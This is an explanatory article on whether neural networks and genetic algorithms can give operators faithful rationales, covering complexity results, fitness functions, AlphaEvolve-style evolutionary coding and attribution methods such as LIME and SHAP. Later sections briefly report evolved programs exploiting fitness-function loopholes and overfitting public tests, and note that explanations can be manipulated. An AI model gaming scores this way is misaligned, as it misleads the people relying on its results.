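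The model in this example is a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. Finding its shortest reason is easy, because one can rank the values by how strongly each supports the actual output and then check whether the top k are enough. The problem is in the class PTIME, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Barceló and colleagues compare perceptrons with free binary decision diagrams and multilayer perceptrons. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes/no questions in which no path contains the same question twice, and a decision tree is a special case. A multilayer perceptron is a network with hidden layers, which here use ReLUs.

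| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | PTIME | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular list a sufficient reason? | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Would changing at most k values reverse the output? | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |

NP contains the problems for which someone can quickly verify a "yes" answer if given the right evidence, even if finding that evidence is slow. NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most computer scientists believe that no PTIME method can solve them. coNP contains the problems for which someone can quickly verify a "no" answer if given the right evidence. For instance, someone can show that a list is not a sufficient reason by producing one combination of the other values that changes the output.

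Σ₂ᵖ (pronounced "sigma two p") contains the problems that would be in NP if a machine could answer any NP question instantly. Computer scientists strongly believe, but have not proved, that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP. Finding the shortest reason for a multilayer network's output is one of these hardest problems because it involves a search within a search. For each candidate list of input values, the method must check that no combination of the remaining values would change the output. If a network has 40 binary inputs and the list fixes 10, there are 2^30 combinations, or just over a billion. A clever method can skip many of them, but no known method does so efficiently for every network.

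These results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but they concern the hardest cases, and a particular airport-rating network might be much easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this, and do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. By their measure, finding the shortest reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, although an operator can trace a small tree by hand. The ranking also depends on the question. Counting how many combinations of unknown values would lead to acceptance is easy for decision diagrams, but as hard for a perceptron as for a multilayer network. Networks are also not the only difficult models, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) mentions similar hardness results for collections of decision trees.

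An operator may not need the shortest list. A program can start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time, as long as a separate verification program confirms that the output can't change. The resulting list contains nothing redundant, although a shorter one may exist. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as a baseline and shows that the difficulty of finding the shortest list depends on how inputs interact. If each input has its own small network and the model adds up their outputs, the number of verification queries needed grows only in proportion to the model's size. If small groups of inputs can interact, the problem is again at least as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

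Refaeli and colleagues nevertheless found shortest reasons in practice for networks with limited interactions, trained on nine sets of tabular data. On average, the reasons contained between 1.6% and 31% of the inputs, depending on the dataset, and took between 40 seconds and 14 minutes to find, which is too slow for a pilot with a damaged aircraft. They guarantee the output only against small changes in the other inputs. They are also only part of a rationale. An operator who learns that the runway and the weather were sufficient for a recommendation still does not know how the two were weighed, or why another airport came second.

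### Do networks lack structure?

Neural networks have a great deal of structure, so the NASA group's remark that they lack the necessary structure is easy to take too literally. They have layers, patterns of active ReLUs that each correspond to an exact weighted sum, and, at least in the toy models, features arranged in regular shapes. Some of this structure matches human concepts. Elhage and colleagues point to units in image-recognition networks that reliably detect curves, and to similar units in different networks.

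An ordinary trained network is not organized around the factors an operator considers. Its designers can choose inputs with familiar names, such as time and medical care, and an output with a clear meaning, such as an airport's rating. But between the two, training can combine the inputs in any way that reduces the error. If the designers feed in radar images or raw weather data instead, even the inputs don't correspond to factors an operator would name.

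This freedom is also why people use networks. The designers of the Emergency Landing Planner left out the danger of rough terrain. Given good enough records, a network might have learned about that danger without anyone programming it in, but an operator couldn't tell from the weights whether it had.

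## Is a genetic algorithm unexplainable in the same way?

Researchers who work on genetic algorithms share part of the NASA group's concern. Singh, Brownlee and Cairns (2022) write in *Towards Explainable Metaheuristic* that how such an algorithm reaches a solution "remains largely unexplained to the end-user". In *The intersection of evolutionary computation and explainable AI*, Bacardit, Brownlee and colleagues (2022) see open research questions in explaining evolutionary computation, the wider family of methods that includes genetic algorithms. But people usually write the formula a genetic algorithm uses to compare options, and an operator can often use it as a rationale.

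### One generation by hand

Suppose a flight has to get past four storm cells in a row and can pass each one to the north (N) or south (S). A route is then a string of four letters, such as NNSN.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes if north | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Minutes if south | 16 | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| Turbulence if north | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Turbulence if south | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

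Each change of side adds 6 minutes. The airline's planners have decided that a unit of turbulence is as bad as five extra minutes, so the fitness function is:

fitness = 100 - minutes - 5 × turbulence

NNSN takes 57 minutes plus 12 for changing sides twice, or 69 in total. One unit of turbulence subtracts another 5, so its fitness is 100 - 69 - 5 = 26.

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, in this case four:

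| Route | Minutes | Turbulence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSN | 69 | 1 | 26 |
| SNNN | 66 | 2 | 24 |
| NNNS | 67 | 2 | 23 |
| NSNS | 79 | 1 | 16 |

Selection determines which routes become parents. A common method, the tournament, draws candidates at random and picks the fittest. Suppose the draws pair NNSN with NSNS, and SNNN with NNNS. The winners are NNSN and SNNN.

Crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the ends. If the cut comes after the second letter, NNSN and SNNN produce NNNN and SNSN. Mutation then changes a few letters at random, which might turn SNSN into SNSS.

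NNNN takes 58 minutes with two units of turbulence, so its fitness is 32, the highest so far. SNSS scores 21. If the best four of the six routes survive, the next generation is NNNN, NNSN, SNNN and NNNS, and the cycle repeats. Real searches are larger. Singh and colleagues, for example, ran theirs for 100 generations with 100 candidates, each a string of 100 ones and zeros.

### What the fitness function can explain

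Suppose the search stops with NNNN still ranked first, and the operator asks why it is better than NNSN. NNNN saves 11 minutes, which is worth 11 points, and has one more unit of turbulence, which takes away 5, so it comes out 6 points ahead. This answer is faithful because the algorithm ranked the two routes by these scores. It is also contrastive and uses quantities that a dispatcher works with every day.

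The operator can also ask about a route that the search never tried. NSSN takes 69 minutes without turbulence and scores 31, one point less than NNNN. The search did not use this comparison to reach its recommendation, so the comparison justifies the recommendation rather than explaining it. It still gives the operator a sound reason to prefer NNNN and shows that the two routes are nearly equal.

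If the operator proposes SSSS, the system can reply that this route is better than the one it recommended. SSSS takes 62 minutes without turbulence and scores 38. The system can then change its recommendation, which is the kind of exchange Lachter and colleagues wanted. This only requires a way to enter a route and run the fitness function on it.

These answers depend on how people wrote the fitness function. If fitness comes from a simulation that returns a single number, the system can still rank two routes but cannot break the difference between them into parts. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, therefore suggest stating variables, objectives and constraints explicitly, and keeping the parts of an objective separate.

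The function can also leave out something important. Singh and colleagues describe a schedule that minimizes distance or cost but ignores what suits the people who have to follow it. They also warn that these algorithms are good at finding loopholes. If the storm planner had no data on turbulence south of the cells and recorded it as 0, the search would favor southern routes, and the breakdown would list low turbulence as a reason for choosing them. A dispatcher who knew the area might notice the error, because the display would show turbulence as a separate factor.

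### What it cannot explain

The fitness function can compare routes that someone has named, but it cannot show that no better route exists. There are only 16 routes here, so anyone can score them all and find that SSSS is the best. With 40 storm cells there would be more than a trillion routes, and a genetic algorithm would score only a tiny fraction of them.

The search missed SSSS largely through bad luck. NSNS was the only starting route that passed south of the second cell, and it did not survive. All four survivors pass north of that cell, so crossover among them can never produce SSSS. Mutation could bring the missing letter back, but changing any one letter of NNNN lowers its fitness by 6 to 9 points, and at least three letters have to change to improve it. NNNN is a local optimum, a solution that is better than all its neighbors but not the best overall.

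If the mutation had changed the second letter of SNSN instead of the last, it would have produced the route SSSN, which has a fitness of 35 and is one letter away from SSSS. Software generates such random choices from a starting number called the seed. Running the search again with the same seed normally gives the same answer, while a new seed may give a different one. A chance mutation of the fourth letter explains why the operator got NNNN, but it is not a reason to fly that route.

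The line of descent has the same weakness. A log of the search would show that NNNN came from NNSN and SNNN. But NNNN would take 58 minutes with two units of turbulence whatever its parents were, even if it had been in the starting population. Its ancestry is part of why the algorithm recommended it, but the operator can't use that ancestry to judge whether the recommendation is good.

Randomness also complicates "What if?" queries. Suppose an operator lowers the penalty for turbulence, runs the search again and gets a different route. The new penalty may be the reason, or the search may have taken another path by chance. Using the same seed doesn't fully solve this, because the new penalty changes the scores, which changes the choice of parents and so the rest of the search. A better check is to score the old and new routes under both penalties.

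### What an exact method adds

Exact optimization methods can prove that no better solution exists. In the storm example the proof is short. If we ignore the time lost by changing sides and choose the side with the lower penalty in each cell, counting a unit of turbulence as five minutes, the penalties are 14, 15, 14 and 14. They total 57, so no route can score above 43. Changing sides at least once adds at least 6 to the penalty, so a route that does so cannot score above 37. Only NNNN and SSSS never change sides, and SSSS, the better of the two, scores 38, so it is the best route.

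A proof or bound of this kind is an optimality certificate, and it is useful even when incomplete. If an exact method had found only NNNN when time ran out, it could still prove that no route is more than 11 points better (43 - 32). A genetic algorithm on its own would return NNNN without such a bound.

Exact methods can also identify the constraint that decided the result. If the aircraft has fuel for 60 minutes, NNNN is the only possible route, and the fuel limit rules out SSSS. A dispatcher who added two minutes of fuel before departure would allow a route that scores 6 points higher. If the limit were 57 minutes, an exact method could prove that no route satisfies it, whereas a genetic algorithm could only keep failing to find one. In problems where all quantities vary continuously and combine as weighted sums, solvers also report how much the best score would improve for each extra unit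 of fuel or time, which economists call the shadow price.

This advantage has limits. For hard problems, the proof may take too long to find or contain millions of cases, too many for an operator to read. The operator then has to trust the solver or a program that checks its work. The certificate also shows only that SSSS is the best route under the formula, which assumes that a unit of turbulence is worth five minutes.

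A result can be valuable without proof that it is the best possible. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to guide an evolutionary search, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. According to *AlphaEvolve*, the paper on the system, researchers had tried for 56 years to get below 49 with a method of this general kind. Anyone can check that the new method works, but that check does not show that 47 multiplications are too few. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, where the best known method uses 23 multiplications, nobody knows the minimum.

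### Plans, networks and rules

The 2017 warning refers to genetic algorithms in general, but whether an operator can get a rationale depends on what the algorithm evolves.

| What evolves | What fitness usually measures | What the operator can read |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, such as a route | The plan's time, turbulence and so on | The plan and its result on each factor |
| The weights of a neural network | How well the network performs | The network's outputs |
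| A rule or formula | How well the rule performs, sometimes also its length | The rule itself, if it is short enough |

An evolved neural network is as hard to interpret as any other. Its fitness score might show that it agreed with dispatchers in 95% of past cases, but not why it recommends Cheyenne today.

Evolved rules can be much clearer. In genetic programming, the candidates are small programs or formulas, and crossover swaps parts of one for parts of another. Suppose the goal is a formula that predicts dispatchers' ratings of airports from scores for time (T), medical care (M) and safety (S). The search might find min(T, M), which rates an airport by the lower of its time and medical care scores. The operator can read and dispute this rule without knowing how it evolved.

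But programs often grow without getting any better, which researchers call bloat. The same search might return:

max(min(T, M), min(T, M) - S × S)

S × S is never negative, so the part after the comma can never exceed min(T, M). The formula always gives the same rating as min(T, M), and safety has no effect. An operator who saw S in the formula could easily conclude that the system takes safety into account. Software that simplifies formulas could remove the extra part here, but a program with hundreds of such parts may be no easier to read than a neural network.

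Designers can reward short programs to limit bloat. Zhou and colleagues describe fitness functions based on minimum description length, which favor rules that give the shortest combined description of the rules and the data. Other searches treat accuracy and simplicity as separate goals. But shorter rules may fit the data less well, and Zhou and colleagues caution that some problems need a complex model.

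Learning classifier systems evolve sets of if-then rules. One rule might recommend an airport if its medical score is above 0.7 and its time score is above 0.5. Each rule is easy to read, but several can apply to the same airport, and some systems combine their votes. An operator would need to see which rules applied and how much weight each had. Zhou and colleagues note that some of these systems replace ordinary rules with hyper-ellipsoids, which are rounded regions in a space with one dimension per factor. Few dispatchers would find these regions intuitive.

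### Methods for explaining the search

Researchers have developed several ways to learn more from an evolutionary search than its final answer. Many show developers how the search behaved. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe plots that trace the ancestry of solutions or show where a search got stuck. An explanation is more directly useful to an operator if it describes what good solutions have in common or what each solution gives up.

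One approach uses a surrogate, a fast model that learns to predict fitness from candidates the algorithm has already scored. Designers often use surrogates to save time when the real fitness function is slow, but Singh and colleagues also use one for explanation. They take the best solution found, change one variable at a time, and record how much the predicted fitness changes. They report that, on four standard test problems, the surrogate captured key characteristics of the problem as it learned from successive generations.

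Changing one variable at a time can mislead, however. Even with the real fitness function, changing each letter of NNNN separately loses 8, 7, 6 and 9 points respectively. An operator might conclude that every part of the route is well chosen, yet changing all four letters gives a better route. Singh and colleagues included a test problem with this difficulty, Trap5, which rewards steps towards an inferior solution. A surrogate also adds its own errors, and *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that many methods explain the surrogate without separating its quirks from the behavior of the system it imitates.

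*Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions* (Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for partial solutions, which fix some choices and leave the rest open. The search favours patterns that fix few choices, have a high average fitness and contain nothing unnecessary. In the storm example, the pattern ?SS? means passing south of the two middle cells and either side of the others. The four routes that fit it have an average fitness of 34.5, compared with 26 for all 16 routes. A dispatcher can see why, since the air north of those two cells is turbulent. The pattern would also give the dispatcher a reason to question NNNN, which doesn't fit it.

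The patterns such a method finds depend on the solutions it examines. After one generation, all four surviving routes pass north of the second cell. A program that examined only those four might present this as a feature of good routes, when it is an accident of the search. Catalano and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing a random sample from all possible solutions. They report that their method found useful patterns in standard test problems without making the search worse, but those problems have known structures, and an airline's problem may not have one.

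Another option is to stop combining the goals into one score. A trade-off front, or Pareto front, contains every solution that no other solution beats on one goal without being worse on another. For time and turbulence, the storm example has only two:

| Route | Minutes | Turbulence |
|---|---|---|
| NNNN | 58 | 2 |
| SSSS | 62 | 0 |

All the other routes take at least 65 minutes, so SSSS is faster and at least as smooth. The operator has to decide whether saving four minutes is worth two units of turbulence. If avoiding one unit is worth more than two minutes, SSSS is better. The operator can see this trade-off from the front without anyone having to defend the five-minute figure in the original formula.

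Optimization researcher Kalyanmoy Deb and his colleagues proposed "innovization", which means looking for rules that the solutions on such a front share. Here, neither route changes sides, so the rule would be to pick a side and stay on it. Two routes are weak evidence for a general rule, but a real front may have hundreds of solutions. A shared rule could then give operators something to remember and apply to the next flight.

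A front from a genetic algorithm is only an approximation and may lack some of the best solutions. It is also hard to display when there are more than three goals. Zhou and colleagues note that lines in some plots overlap too much to read, and that methods that compress the goals into two dimensions can lose the connection between the plot and the goals people care about.

The MAP-Elites method keeps the best solution in each of several categories that the user chooses. If the categories were turbulence levels 0, 1 and 2, it would try to keep the best route for each, so a smooth route could not disappear just because a bumpier one scored higher early on. Singh and colleagues describe earlier work that aimed to increase users' trust by letting them choose from such a set. This gives operators more control, but they still need the scores to know what each choice involves.

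### When a language model writes the changes

Since 2025, AlphaEvolve and similar systems have combined evolutionary search with language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a population of programs that a language model repeatedly modifies; the user typically supplies the fitness function. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it for hard combinatorial optimization problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems.

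These systems evolve code that often has comments in plain English, but the comments may not give a reliable rationale, because the fitness function normally scores what the program does and not whether its comments are accurate. A sample of evolved code in *AlphaEvolve* contains the comment "Increase scale slightly for better exploration." Two lines later, the program multiplies the scale by 0.2. The comment may mean that an earlier version used a smaller number, but someone who has only the finished program can't tell. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade programs for simplicity, which could make the code easier to follow.

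Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four similar systems on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 steps, but the chain from the starting program to the best one had a median of six steps in mathematics and four in programming, which is short enough for a developer to read. Most of the other steps were dead ends, and about 30% of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

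The researchers also tested how repeatable the improvements were. At each of 36 points where a run had found a new best program, they gave a language model the same prompt ten times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. So the particular program a user receives is partly a matter of chance, as NNNN was.

A program's success may also come from better numerical settings rather than from new ideas in its code. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their numerical settings. With 24 trials per program, they matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 cases. In those cases, a user who credited the later code with a clever new idea would probably have been wrong. Changing one part of a program and measuring the effect, as this experiment did, gives better evidence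 of why the program works than reading its comments.

High scores do not always carry over to new cases either. In the programming contests, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, meaning they improved on the public tests but not on the hidden ones. On one problem, the ShinkaEvolve system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests although its public score rose. Comparing fitness scores would have correctly explained why the system chose that program, but would have misled anyone who relied on the comparison.

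Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, show how experts cope with such a system. They gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and the group set up more than 2,300 experiments. The resulting programs were often thousands of lines long, so the mathematicians mostly judged them by their scores, the mathematical objects they produced, and pictures of those objects. One mathematician could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Some let a search continue, hoping for a simpler solution.

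The mathematicians also found loopholes, and usually responded by rewriting the fitness function and starting again. One program, for example, got a better score by redefining the length of a list. In another case, a participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit because the search didn't measure progress toward a solution. This is a form of negotiation, but the people were correcting the goal, not disputing a reason the system had given. Some searches took days, far too long for an aircraft in flight. The study had no comparison group, and most of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind, so it is better evidence of how people used AlphaEvolve than of how well their methods worked.

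### How far the warning applies

For a route planner with a fitness function made of named factors, the 2017 warning is mostly wrong. The fitness function contains the constraints and weights that the NASA pattern requires, and the operator can add options, change the weights and get a faithful comparison of any two routes. This works even if the routes do not come from an orderly search. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner also used a search that could miss the best route.

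The genetic algorithm lacks a good basis for confidence that its recommendation is the best available. Designers could run it with several seeds. If nine out of ten runs returned SSSS, an operator would have good reason to doubt a tenth that returned NNNN. But agreement would not prove that a route was the best, because all ten runs could end at the same local optimum. A bound from an exact method would help more. In the storm example, the operator would learn that NNNN scores 32 and that no route can score above 43, and could then decide whether to keep looking.

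The warning is much more accurate when the fitness function is a black box, or when the genetic algorithm evolves a neural network or a very long program. In those cases, the operator can see which candidate scored highest but not why.

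## Can a rationale be computed after the fact from inputs and outputs?

A program can test a network without anyone interpreting its weights, by changing an input, recording the new output, and repeating this thousands of times. Most post-hoc explanation methods, which produce an account of an output after the fact, rely on such experiments, and some also use the network's gradients. If one of these methods gave operators a faithful rationale, the NASA group's warning about neural networks would be much weaker.

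### Extracting rules from a network

Two decades before the 2017 warning, researchers already had methods for computing a rationale from inputs and outputs. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a mid-1990s program that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network.

TREPAN first has the network label all the training examples. It then adds questions to the tree one at a time, starting where a new question could do most to bring the tree into line with the network:

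priority = (share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 - agreement with the network there)

A branch that 20% of cases reach, and where the tree matches the network 70% of the time, has a priority of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A branch that 50% of cases reach, with 95% agreement, has a priority of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so TREPAN works on the smaller branch first.

Ordinary tree-learning programs have fewer examples to learn from as the branches divide. TREPAN can generate more examples that fit a branch and have the network label them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question in the tree. A question can also combine conditions, such as "are at least two of these three true?"

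The min(T, M) network rates an airport by the lower of its time and medical care scores. Suppose a system accepts an airport if this rating is at least 0.5. A perfectly extracted rule would be "accept if T and M are both at least 0.5". An operator could read this rule and dispute either threshold.

The invented examples can also reveal differences between networks that don't show up in the training data. A network that computes min(T, M) and one that ignores medical care may agree on every airport in the data. But TREPAN chooses each factor's value separately, so it would invent some airports with poor medical care and fast arrival, and the two networks would label many of these differently.

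Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

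TREPAN's trees had only 9 to 12 questions on average, and they were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. But they disagreed with the network on between 1 in 24 and 1 in 7 test cases. A display could catch these disagreements by running both the tree and the network and comparing their answers, but it would miss cases where they give the same answer for different reasons. If the tree accepts Cheyenne for its runway and the network accepts it for its arrival time, the operator sees the runway given as the reason when the network's advice was based on the arrival time. The networks were also small, with at most 40 hidden units.

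Other researchers extracted rules in different forms. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik had already combined networks with rules from experts, and they report that the rules they extracted after training were nearly as accurate as the networks. In *Providing Understanding of the Behavior of Feedforward Neural Networks*, Huang and Endsley (1997) extracted fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "fuel is low" can be partly true. They tested their method on pilots' decisions in combat and found it effective.

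Arbatli, Kavaklioglu and Akin (1997), in *Rule extraction from trained neural networks using genetic algorithms*, used genetic algorithms to explain neural networks, the two methods in the NASA group's warning. Markowska-Kaczmar and Chumieja later took a similar approach with GEX, a program that produces if-then rules. The "if" part restricts the network's inputs and the "then" part names a class.

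So people could extract approximate rules from networks long before 2017, but those rules go out of date. Endsley points out that developers may update a learning system every day, week or month. After each update, someone would have to extract the rules again.

### Gradients and LIME

Many newer methods explain a single output instead of the whole network. They score each input by its contribution to that output, an approach called feature attribution.

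The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. Training uses a different gradient, the slope of the error with respect to each weight. At Cheyenne, where T = 0.6 and M = 0.9, the network's output is T, so the gradient is 1 for time and 0 for medical care.

This is correct for small changes. If the medical score fell from 0.9 to 0.8, Cheyenne's rating would still be 0.6. But if the trauma center closed and the score fell to 0, the rating would also fall to 0, so an operator would be wrong to conclude from the gradient that medical care doesn't matter at Cheyenne.

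LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, generates inputs similar to the case being explained and runs the network on each. It then finds the weighted sum of input features that best reproduces the network's outputs, giving the most influence to the inputs closest to that case, and presents the weights as the explanation.

Suppose LIME generates four hypothetical airports around Cheyenne, with time scores of 0.5 or 0.7 and medical scores of 0.8 or 1.0. Time is the weaker factor at all four, so the best weights are 1 for time and 0 for medical care. If the time scores are 0.2 or 1.0 instead, the outputs are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the best weights are 0.875 for time and 0.5 for medical care. The network and the airport are the same in both cases, so medical care gains weight only because someone chose a wider range of arrival times.

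### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. The SHAP method treats the inputs as players and the model's output as the winnings. For n factors, the score of factor j is:

φ(j) = Σ [|S|! × (n - |S| - 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) - v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors. The last bracket is the change in the output when factor j joins the set, and the first bracket weights the sets so that every order of adding the factors counts equally. With two factors, both weights are 1/2.

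The function v(S) is the output when the factors in S have their actual values and the rest have values from a baseline. The table gives v for Cheyenne with two possible baselines. One is an imaginary airport that scores zero on both factors, and the other is Denver (T = 0.8, M = 0.6).

| Factors taken from Cheyenne | Zero baseline | Denver as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | min(0, 0) = 0 | min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6 |
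| Time only | min(0.6, 0) = 0 | min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Medical care only | min(0, 0.9) = 0 | min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8 |
| Both | min(0.6, 0.9) = 0.6 | min(0.6, 0.9) = 0.6 |

From the zero baseline, time adds nothing if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.3. Medical care also gets 0.3. From Denver, time adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is -0.1, and medical care gets +0.1. The Denver scores add up to 0 because both airports have a rating of 0.6.

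SHAP usually averages over many baselines from the training data. It commonly draws the missing values either from all the data or only from examples that resemble the known values. The second method can give a score to a factor that the network ignores. If airports with long runways tend to have better hospitals nearby, knowing the runway length changes the expected rating, even if the network doesn't use runway length.

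*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that, for suitable choices of v and the baseline, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three attractive properties, one of which is that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. But a different v gives different scores. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with each factor. Ten factors give 1,024 sets and 30 give more than a billion, so SHAP usually estimates the scores.

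Integrated gradients, another popular method, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up each factor's effect along the way. On the line from zero to Cheyenne, time is always the weaker factor, so it gets the entire 0.6 and medical care gets nothing.

| Method | Time | Medical care | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | What would a tiny change in each score do to the rating? |
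| LIME, narrow range | 1 | 0 | Which weighted sum fits airports very similar to Cheyenne? |
| LIME, wider range of times | 0.875 | 0.5 | Which weighted sum fits a more varied group? |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.3 | 0.3 | How do the factors share the credit for 0.6, averaged over the orders of adding them? |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.6 | 0 | How do they share it if both scores rise steadily together? |
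| Shapley values, Denver as baseline | -0.1 | +0.1 | How do Cheyenne's differences from Denver offset each other? |

Each row correctly answers a different question, but an operator who sees a single bar chart labeled "importance" can't tell which one. If the chart shows two equal bars, the operator might expect a better hospital to raise Cheyenne's rating, but it can't while time is the weaker factor. If the chart shows no bar for medical care, the operator might ignore news that the trauma center has closed.

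### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have produced a different result. To find one, the system needs a definition of what counts as a different result and a measure of distance between inputs. It then searches for the inputs closest to the original ones that produce such a result.

Suppose the system rejects airports with a rating below 0.5. It would reject Cheyenne if the time score fell by just over 0.1, or if the medical score fell by just over 0.4. The first change is smaller, so a system that gave only the closest counterfactual would show only the time change. The medical change is more useful to an operator who has just heard about a problem at the hospital. A decision often has more than one counterfactual, and a good display would show several.

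Rationales computed from inputs and outputs suit contrastive questions, which ask why one option was chosen over another. For example, Cheyenne and Denver are tied at 0.6, so any rise in Denver's medical score would put it ahead. The operator then knows to check that score before choosing between them.

Anyone can verify a counterfactual by running the network on the changed inputs, but the result only holds for those inputs. In a complicated network, an airport might be rejected with a medical score of 0.45 and accepted with 0.40. Counterfactuals also resemble adversarial examples, which are small input changes that flip a network's output, often for no reason a person would recognize. If the network would have chosen Denver had the wind been 11.2 knots instead of 11.1, the counterfactual probably reflects a quirk of the network rather than a meaningful factor in choosing an airport.

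### Tests of whether the explanations follow the network

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using heat maps that mark the pixels supposedly responsible for an image's label. They checked whether the maps changed when they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers closest to the output. In another test, they shuffled the labels before training, so that the network could only memorize them. Heat maps based on plain gradients passed these tests, but those from a method called guided backpropagation stayed much the same even when the layers near the output were random. Their outlines of objects could look convincing but were no evidence of what the network had learned, so the explanations were plausible without being faithful.

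Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, measured how often popular methods disagree, and ran an online study of how people choose between them. They found that 84% of the people they interviewed ran into such conflicts in their daily work, that the methods often disagree, and that practitioners have no consistent way to resolve the disagreements.

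The Cheyenne example shows that two explanations can conflict without either being wrong, if they answer different questions. Data scientists know which methods they ran, but an operator would normally see the output of one method, chosen by someone else.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more, with developers controlling how much disagreement remains. This would spare users some confusing conflicts, but explanations can agree and still be inadequate. The gradient and the narrow version of LIME agree perfectly at Cheyenne, and both would mislead an operator about the closure of the trauma center.

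Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the provider of the explanations could manipulate them. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they draw conclusions from made-up inputs, on which a model may behave differently than on real cases. This difference can also arise by accident, even if an airline's supplier doesn't mean to deceive anyone. For example, the Shapley values depend on how the network would rate an airport with Denver's arrival time and Cheyenne's hospital, though no such airport exists.

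### When attribution is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from a factor's score how the model would respond if that factor changed. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per factor, each factor's score depends only on that factor's function.

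Two models with a single factor, time (T), show the problem. Model A's rating is T. Model B's is 2T up to T = 0.4 and 1.2 - T above that. Both give 0 at T = 0 and 0.6 at T = 0.6, so any complete method with a zero baseline must give time a score of 0.6 in both. But if T rises from 0.6 to 0.7, model A's rating rises to 0.7 and model B's falls to 0.5.

The theorem extends this to models with many factors. It has two conditions:

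- The factor can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside that neighborhood.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behavior in question near the case with simple piecewise-linear behavior elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a better time score would raise or lower the rating. Let specificity be the lowest chance of getting this right among models where the rating rises, and sensitivity the lowest chance among models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any way of reading the scores:

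specificity ≤ 1 - sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so the scores guarantee nothing better than that.

This is a worst case over all the models that meet the conditions, and the result for a particular airport-rating network might be much better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and picked 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the network's output changed. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and the other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

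SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because the questions were about small changes. On images, no method did much better than chance. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although they cover only two tasks.

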